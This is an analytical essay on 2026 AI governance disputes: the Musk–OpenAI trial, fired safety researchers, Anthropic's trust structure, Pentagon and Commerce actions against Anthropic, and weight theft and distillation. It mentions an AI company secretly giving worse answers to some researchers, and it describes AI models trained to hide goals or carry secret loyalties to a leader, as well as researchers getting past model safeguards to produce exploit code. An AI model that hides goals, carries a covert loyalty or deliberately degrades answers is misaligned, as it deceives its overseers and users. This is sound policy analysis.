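The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks and ended on 18 May 2026. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether the board had been right about Altman. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* adds that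 the court left open how freely a nonprofit can restructure after making promises to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal.

The remaining evidence is sworn testimony, much of it from people with something to gain. Musk, for example, owns a rival AI company. According to The Standard, his lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said that Altman had misled or lied to others. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest, and Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

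Sutskever's testimony against Altman is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he also exposed weaknesses in his memo. Most of the screenshots had come from Murati, and he had not checked her stories with several of the people involved. One accusation concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever admitted that he had not really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review, though he thought at the time that he knew. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

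The directors suspected the chief executive of hiding things from them, so they could not rely on him for the facts, and a wider inquiry might have alerted him. They relied instead on a few executives who had their own quarrels with him. A board with its own investigators might have built a stronger case against him, or found too little evidence for one.

The trial also showed that, as early as 2017, some of OpenAI's founders feared that Musk "could become a dictator". Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. This is an opponent's account, and Musk never got that control. In his deposition, Sutskever said that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that it would be "very hard" for a saint to get there. If he is right, the leaders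 of AI holders are not a random sample of the population, and estimates of how many people are dangerous are of little use in judging them.

Changing the board may also have weakened OpenAI's attention to safety. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. She left at the end of 2024, when OpenAI was dissolving the team where she had studied the risks of AGI, including concentrated power. Her testimony doesn't show that the dispute caused the team's closure a year later.

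### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI had another public dispute after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company asked METR to investigate, and METR's main technical contact there was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues: Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

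OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said that a thorough investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that there was a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

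Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

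In a joint letter on 8 October, the dismissed employees denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could still monitor its newest model. They said the firings were making other employees afraid to speak, and worried that OpenAI would use the firings to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. METR's work did not end, as OpenAI included it among its embedded assessors in November, but the assessors got less access than Altman had promised.

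Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a rule to give an auditor something important. Any holder needs strict rules about sensitive information to keep out thieves and spies. But those rules also give its managers a plausible reason to remove someone who tells outsiders about a danger, and stricter rules make it easier to find a violation.

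OpenAI's removal of the three researchers shows how abuse of control could become easier, because a chief executive who planned such abuse would first want to get rid of the employees most likely to tell an inspector. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI removed them to misuse a model, or that they leaked model weights.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own while competitors continued. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that critics cited this decision against the company in November.

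Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's later share filing as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that slowing AI development will help only if the whole industry does it. Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

There is a reasonable case for pausing only if competitors do too. If the most careful company stops and the others don't, less careful companies take the lead, and the company that stopped may lose the money and influence it needs to make AI safer. But a promise to pause alone is most valuable when competitors are not pausing. A company that will stop only if everyone stops may never have to, and each of its competitors can set the same condition.

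Nine months later, on 18 November, *The MisAnthropic Statement* said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the campaign. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion, and by 24 November the statement had over 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

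The signers seem to share a distrust of Anthropic, but they disagree about what should happen to powerful models. Dan Hendrycks wants to ban publication of the most dangerous weights, while Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which signed the July letter supporting open models. The signatures add no new facts about what Anthropic did, but they show that many people who follow the subject closely no longer trust its reputation for safety.

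When Anthropic dropped the promise, it removed a commitment that outsiders could have held it to, and it showed that a holder can rewrite a rule that only the holder enforces. Dropping the promise did not itself cause any of the three kinds of failure.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Companies can make such rules harder to change by giving someone else power over their leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic each now have a public benefit corporation and a separate body that is supposed to protect the mission.

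A public benefit corporation is a business whose directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the business affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status allows directors to give up profit for safety but does not set how much, so a great deal depends on who chooses the directors.

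Anthropic gave much of that choice to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the Trust's powers alongside those of the shareholders:

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects a majority of the board, but has no general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
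| A | The public, and the co-founders as individuals | The remaining 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' share can therefore win any general vote, however many shares the public buys. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

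If the Trust filled all four of its seats on the seven-member board, its directors could outvote the others and dismiss the chief executive. But in early October it had left one of the four empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Until the Trust filled the seat, its directors could not outvote him if the shareholders' three directors voted together. One of the Trust's own five seats was also empty later that month.

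Other people can also overrule the Trust. Before the share sale, a large enough majority of investors could end its role, which Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details or showing that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The October filing describes the new arrangement more clearly, and Mowshowitz concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders leave.

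In a repeat of OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Anthropic's founders might therefore have an easier time than Altman, who needed his employees to threaten to resign. If the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders and the staff could use their votes to support him. This would protect Anthropic from a hasty or badly informed board, but also protect a popular leader who deserved to go.

There is no public example of Anthropic's Trust using its power against the founders or investors. OpenAI's nonprofit board faced such a test in 2023 and lost to employees and an investor, who did not need to outvote it. Anthropic could be open to similar pressure. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a supplier on that scale has influence even without voting shares.

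OpenAI's nonprofit has also changed since the crisis. It still controls the business, which OpenAI reorganised in 2025 and which is subject to an agreement with state attorneys general. David Schizer, a law professor paid by Musk's side as an expert witness, testified that in 2023 and 2025 the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. The size of the stake does not show that the nonprofit could now dismiss a chief executive whom the staff wanted to keep. A critic quoted by Fortune in June expected that OpenAI might ask to modify its agreement with the attorneys general if the company's structure made selling shares difficult.

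### Whether open conflict is a good sign

These cases come from only two companies, and they became public mainly because someone sued, published a letter or had to file documents. Disputes settled privately leave no such record. The lack of a similar scandal at Google or Moonshot could mean that they are more stable, or that their employees have fewer ways to complain. The cases show how a holder can break down, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

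Visible conflict can be reassuring because it shows that some independence survives inside a company. If one faction had complete control, nobody inside would dare to challenge its leaders. Schizer testified that a nonprofit board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. On that view, OpenAI's directors were doing their job when they fired Altman in 2023. The employees who opposed the firing may also have been a useful check, if the board was making a serious mistake based on second-hand evidence. Which side was protecting the mission depends largely on whether Altman deserved to be fired, which the court did not decide.

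But people can be free to object and still have no effect. OpenAI's directors lost, and the three researchers got publicity but did not get their jobs back. A case in which objections changed what the holder did would be better evidence that a check works. In one small case, Anthropic stopped secretly giving worse answers to some researchers after outsiders criticised the policy. However, reversing that policy was a small sacrifice compared with pausing a model on which its revenue depended.

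## Capture by governments and by insiders

Directors, founders and employees can fight over an AI company, but a government can overrule all of them. In 2026 the American government used its power against Anthropic twice, first as a customer and then as a regulator.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American military used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, under a contract that ruled out some uses. In February 2026 Anthropic and the Department of Defense disagreed about those limits. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Such weapons could identify a target, decide that their rules allowed an attack, and fire without human approval.

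On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This label lets the department refuse to buy from a company and stop defense contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. Hegseth relied on two laws. Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026), a Pentagon official replied a week later that Anthropic was still a designated risk. This was true because the designation under the other law still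 stood.

On 25 September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law behind it, passed in 2018, covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" or disrupt its use. The majority pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

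Anthropic had argued that Congress passed the law to stop hostile states and other saboteurs. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a trade association's critical account of the ruling, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean refusing to allow something, so neither word required a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

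On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

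The majority's concern was reasonable, since a commander cannot rely on a system that might refuse a task halfway through an operation because its maker reads the contract differently. Any customer may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes. But the designation did more than end a contract. It also affected other companies that work for the department, so an AI company that keeps similar limits now risks losing some of them as customers too.

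Anthropic's limits were a safeguard against abuse of control by a government, and the company could enforce them because it controlled the model. Supporters of closed custody value this ability to refuse dangerous requests, but the appeals court accepted that it can be a security risk when the user is the military.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

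The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A French engineer in Boston and her American colleague, for example, might use Claude through the same company account, or through software that sends it requests automatically. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export rules can apply within the United States because the law may treat giving a controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. The firm warned that a company might break the rules if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's request to one of the models,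 even if nobody logged in to Claude.

The government's reasons became clearer over the following weeks. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that officials feared misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, an Anthropic business partner, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

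Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models had found the same flaws in tests, and that every model tested could produce the exploit code, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, this particular trick added almost no risk, and an American order could not have removed Moonshot's model anyway. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so recalling models over one would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

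Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. The company says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong, but this doesn't prove that the order was unreasonable when officials issued it. The officials had just learned of one way past the safeguards and could not yet know whether it led to worse ones. That uncertainty justifies a suspension of a few days better than one of nearly three weeks.

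On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A source told Reuters that there were more than 100 of them, including many of the country's largest companies. The government did not explain how it would choose them. The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

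The loss of service was fairly mild because users could fall back on older Claude models and had only three days to come to rely on Fable 5. A similar interruption could do much more harm to an ambulance service that had used a model for a year. If one such order came every year, the model would be unavailable about 5% of the time.

Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government, and a good regulator might ask for all of them. But Anthropic made them while officials were deciding whether it could sell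 its best model, so outsiders cannot tell how freely it agreed.

### Who chooses the customers

OpenAI faced similar pressure in June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. The American government had not previously asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said that GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Sam Altman told employees that this arrangement was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model", and he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. He wrote publicly that he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

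In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes a CNBC report that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would now need government approval. CNBC cited two unnamed sources, one of whom expected the White House to use Gold Eagle for this. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and called companies' participation "voluntary".

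Both accounts could be true, since the law may let a company refuse, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose its two best models in one evening would hesitate. A president who controlled the partner lists could reward a friendly bank with a head start on repairs or leave a hostile newspaper exposed. There is no evidence that anyone has used the lists this way, but outsiders would have trouble noticing, since the government has not published its criteria.

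*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about access to AI are moving out of ordinary politics and into national security, which is more secretive. It starts with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order asked developers to let the government examine some new models for 30 days before other partners received them. The threshold that determines which models it covers is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it consistently.

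RUSI expects three harmful consequences:

- **Fragmentation:** each company and government sets its own rules for access, so a security researcher may not know what kind of access she has or why somebody else received more.
- **Exclusion:** people outside the United States can lose a model overnight, which encourages their governments to build their own or rely on open Chinese ones.
- **Capture:** each company has to negotiate with the government alone, because the industry has no common standard it can point to when it refuses a demand.

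Companies also have reasons to give in to a government without being threatened. Early cooperation can help a developer win government contracts and keep rivals out. RUSI adds that Trump has favoured government ownership stakes in AI companies, after the government bought 10% of the chipmaker Intel. An official could then use the government's position as regulator, customer and shareholder to influence a developer.

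A shared standard would make it easier for companies to resist improper demands together. But it would not protect them from an order addressed to all of them, and the leading American companies are all under the same jurisdiction.

### The reaction in Europe

The June order cut off American customers too, but foreign governments noticed that it had named their citizens. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that a British member of parliament complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

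The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the shutdown as the first real use of a "kill switch" against AI users and cites earlier interruptions of other American services, such as Adobe's 2019 suspension of its products in Venezuela after an order from Trump. The council points out that keeping data and computers in France would not help if an American company still controlled the model. It wants Europe to train its own advanced models, using a share of the computing power that European governments are already paying for.

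This would take years. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed measures to triple the European Union's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan notes that Europe's only frontier AI company is France's Mistral, whose models trail American ones, and that under the proposed rules only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, suggested pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubted that closing a small gap in ability would justify a race, and preferred smaller models that need less electricity.

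A European model would protect European users from the US government, but its holder would have to obey a European government. A dissident in a country whose government had become repressive would be no safer. European holders would reduce the risk more if customers in each country could also switch to a foreign holder, because two governments would then have to cut them off. Open weights offer similar protection sooner, and RUSI thinks restrictions will push poorer countries towards them. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

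### A leader who no longer needs other people

A chief executive could misuse a model without a government order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which considers how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this.

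Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can delay, and engineers can tell a journalist. AI that could replace these people might not refuse anything. They imagine an army buying robots and training them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. If the president then ordered the robots to close parliament, some of them might obey.

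An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. Suppose a company's AI systems do most of its research. The chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass this loyalty to its successor. The company might then sell one of these models to the army, whose testers would see a system that appeared to follow instructions. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues considered such deception basic and easy to discover, but expected it to become harder to detect. *AI Integrity* (2026) puts sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks to carry out and associates them with insider access, which simpler sabotage may not need.

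Even without robots or hidden loyalties, a leader could gain a dangerous advantage by keeping the best model to himself. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an AI system, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. One person with exclusive access could have them plan a campaign, look for loopholes in the constitution and break into military communications. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers can use their company's unreleased model without restriction. It adds that a company might gain such power unintentionally if a government came to depend on its systems for critical operations.

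These dangers reinforce one another. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best model could use it to hide a loyalty that nobody else's tools could find. Closed custody can make this easier. If a company keeps its most dangerous model from the public, and then from most of its own staff, fewer people could steal or misuse it, but fewer could notice what the chief executive was doing with it.

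Nobody has documented a case of this kind. The scenarios assume AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and some also assume that governments and armies rely on it heavily. They are therefore weaker evidence than the events of 2026, in which a government overruled a model's holder. But the lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because a hidden loyalty that worked would go undetected.

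Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards against each danger:

| Danger | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups; let no single person command enough military AI to seize power |
| Hidden loyalty | Let auditors examine models, training data and code; log how staff use AI inside the company; use several independent suppliers for military systems |
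| Exclusive access | Share strong models with staff, auditors and different branches of government; secure unrestricted models even against senior executives |

They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because a leader who would seize an easy opportunity might not go to the trouble of creating one. Other powerful people might also resist a change that reduced their own power.

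Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to put limits on government use into their contracts, partly because a government cannot change a contract by itself. The Pentagon dispute reveals a weakness in this proposal. The Pentagon did not need to change Anthropic's contract, since it could penalise the company for insisting on it and look for another supplier. Buying military AI from several companies makes a hidden loyalty less dangerous, but also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses to drop its limits.

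The law may not deter insiders much either. *AI Integrity* observes that no court appears to have tested whether America's main computer crime law covers employees who corrupt a model through access they legitimately have. An AI system trained only to obey the law might help a chief executive plant a hidden loyalty in a model, because doing so is not clearly illegal. Davidson and colleagues recommend explicitly prohibiting such help.

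### One switch for safety and for control

The power to withdraw a hosted model is the main safety advantage of closed custody. If a terrorist group discovers that a model can help it make a virus, the holder can stop the model everywhere within minutes. But anyone who can give orders to the holder can use the same power. In June the government ordered Anthropic to turn the models off, and Anthropic complied. Because Anthropic could already do this, the government didn't have to seize any computers or learn how Claude works.

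A government may gain more by threatening to suspend a model than by suspending it, since a suspension usually also hurts the government's own hospitals and companies that depend on the model. It could privately tell the company holding the model that access will continue if the company removes a limit on surveillance or hands over a critic's records. The model would keep working normally, so the public might never learn about the bargain.

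Open weights remove both this leverage and the protection. A holder could try to keep only the protection by making the switch hard for anyone to use, but the delay would also help the terrorists.

Hosted access allows smaller measures than a full shutdown. Before the order, Anthropic was already sending suspicious cybersecurity requests to an older model. The government could have asked it to send all cybersecurity requests there while investigators studied Amazon's report, and people using Fable 5 for other tasks, such as translating a letter, would have kept access. But officials would have had to trust the classifiers to recognise those requests, and that was one of the things they doubted.

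### Why a government should have this power

There is a strong case that elected governments should be able to order a recall. A company loses money when it withdraws its best product, so it may wait too long for proof of danger. The government may know from its intelligence services that someone is planning an attack, and it has to deal with the consequences if the attack succeeds. Voters can also replace a government, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic itself wrote, in its statement objecting to the June order, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

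Giving an outside body the power to stop a model also helps against capture by insiders. If a chief executive is using a company's best model to spy on parliament, his employees may be unable to stop him, but the police could get a court order and have the data centre's electricity cut off. Likewise, a company that can refuse to help with mass surveillance provides some protection against a president who orders it. The company and the government can restrain each other only while they remain independent. A company whose leaders depend on the president's favour, or a government that depends on one company's AI, provides much less protection.

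The same reasoning doesn't give a government the right to direct how a model works. A government that can only stop a model can interrupt a hospital's service, but it cannot make the model search citizens' messages. The Pentagon dispute involved the more dangerous question of what a model may do for the state. Neither a company nor a defence secretary is an ideal judge of whether the military may use AI to watch Americans. A legislature could decide after a public debate, and its decision would bind every supplier equally.

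### Conditions for a lawful recall

Governments already accept some legal limits on similar powers. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, and RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified American threshold. The 2018 law that Hegseth used against Anthropic also requires more of officials than the June letter offered:

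| Safeguard | Supply-chain law of 2018 | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | The head of the agency must find in writing that action is necessary for national security | The letter gave no specific details, according to Anthropic |
| Smaller measures considered | The agency must find that less intrusive ones are not reasonably available | No such finding known; the order covered every foreign national |
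| Chance to respond | Before the decision, or soon afterwards in an emergency | Negotiations after the models were off |
| Outside review | The company can go to the appeals court within 60 days | Anthropic complied and negotiated |

These conditions did not settle whether the Pentagon had acted properly. The department used the emergency exception to exclude Anthropic before hearing its objections, and the D.C. Circuit considered this fair. The court also gave officials extra deference because the case involved national security. But Lin, who reviewed the parallel designation, concluded that officials had wanted to punish a critic. Good procedures are of limited use if judges accept the government's account of the danger without much scrutiny.

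The courts were also slow. Lin ruled almost six months after the designation and the appeals court nearly a month after that, by which time a suspended model could be obsolete. An emergency recall should therefore expire automatically. Under a two-week limit, the government would have had to convince a judge by 26 June that Fable 5 was still too dangerous to restore. The judge would need advice from technical experts who worked for neither Anthropic nor the government. Automatic expiry could let a dangerous model return too early if the evidence was incomplete, but the government could suspend it again when it learned more.

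Further conditions would make it harder to use a recall as a threat. The law could require officials to publish the level of danger that justifies a recall and apply that standard to every model with the same ability. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, officials would have to explain why they suspended only Fable 5. The law could also let them demand changes that reduced the danger, but not concessions such as a share of the company or an end to its limits on surveillance. RUSI also recommends limiting access to what a particular review needs and ending it when the review is over, so that a safety test doesn't become permanent use of the model.

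Some evidence would have to remain secret, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. A court or legislative committee could examine it in private, provided its members did not owe their positions to the officials who ordered the recall. The government could still publish the date of each order, the models it covered and the reason in general terms. Otherwise, customers could not tell whether a company had withdrawn a model by choice or under secret pressure.

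## How long restriction lasts

Recalling a model achieves little if people can get the same ability from another model, as Anthropic argued when the government made it withdraw Fable 5. The case for keeping a model closed therefore depends partly on how long its abilities would stay hard to get elsewhere.

The capabilities of a restricted model can spread in four ways. Someone may steal the weights, someone may use the model without permission, a competitor may distil it, or another developer may build an equally capable model and publish its weights.

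### Theft of the weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale for judging how well a company protects its weights. Each of the five security levels should usually stop attackers up to a certain strength:

| Level | Strongest attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
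| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the same states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so if a government could steal one for $10 million, theft would be much cheaper than development. Nevo and colleagues thought stopping the most capable attackers would take years of further investment.

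Some defences slow the thief down. At 100 megabytes per second, a three-terabyte model takes about eight hours to copy. If the holder limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying takes about 35 days, and security staff have much longer to notice. The limit doesn't help against an insider who walks out with the drives.

The companies disclose little about where they stand on RAND's scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers, including criminal groups. It did not promise to stop a sophisticated insider or a state that specifically targeted it. This level of protection is close to SL3, but weaker against insiders. In their joint statement of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but did not say which attackers this would stop.

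Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but a spy agency that stole a model would have no reason to announce it and good reason to keep the model to itself. A theft by a state could therefore help one government against another without making the model any easier for criminals to get. But if a thief posted the weights online, the restriction would end for everyone.

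### The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

Outsiders can also use a closed model without stealing it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to about fifty organisations. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group of outsiders was using it the same day. They got in through a vendor's systems after guessing where the model was hosted. The group shared information about unreleased AI models in a private chat channel, and at least one person involved reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor.

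Bloomberg first reported the story on 21 April, after the group had shown its reporters the model working. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's systems. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group reportedly still had access but had not used the model for cyberattacks.

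The group could use Mythos Preview but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But two weeks is long enough to do damage. If the group had used the model to write an exploit, the exploit would have kept working after it lost access, until someone fixed the flaw.

David Lindner, a security executive at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access, so a leak was "bound to happen". If 3,000 people had access and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. People who would share a login with a curious friend are far more common than Bostrom's one in a million.

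Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. That is possible, but the only publicly known intruders were hobbyists who knew someone at a contractor.

### Distillation

Outsiders cannot start distilling a model until its developer gives somebody access, because distillation requires the model's answers. Keeping a model entirely in-house therefore delays distillation as well as misuse.

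Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the leading American models averaged about 76% and that Kimi K3 scored far lower, although it was the best open-weight model so far at such tasks. The site suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One plausible reason is that a student model learns little about writing exploits from a teacher whose safeguards stop it from writing them. If so, classifiers that block dangerous answers also slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

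Nobody outside these companies can say how much of an open model's skill comes from distillation and how much from its developer's own research. Amodei thinks distillation has a large effect, but he runs a company that sells the models being copied.

Developers could also allow distillation. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) suggests that closed-model companies sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs. A seller could leave out the most dangerous subjects, but it would give up some of its lead in everything else.

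### An open model catches up

The restriction on Mythos Preview became much less effective when the Chinese company Zhipu AI published GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates that release to August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the new model was good at building complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had been. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

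Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe a free competitor as dangerous. But Lambert (2026), who had been arguing that people exaggerated the danger of open models, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview.

### Measuring the gap

Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones. They usually take an open model's score on a set of tests, find the first closed model that did as well, and measure the time between the two.

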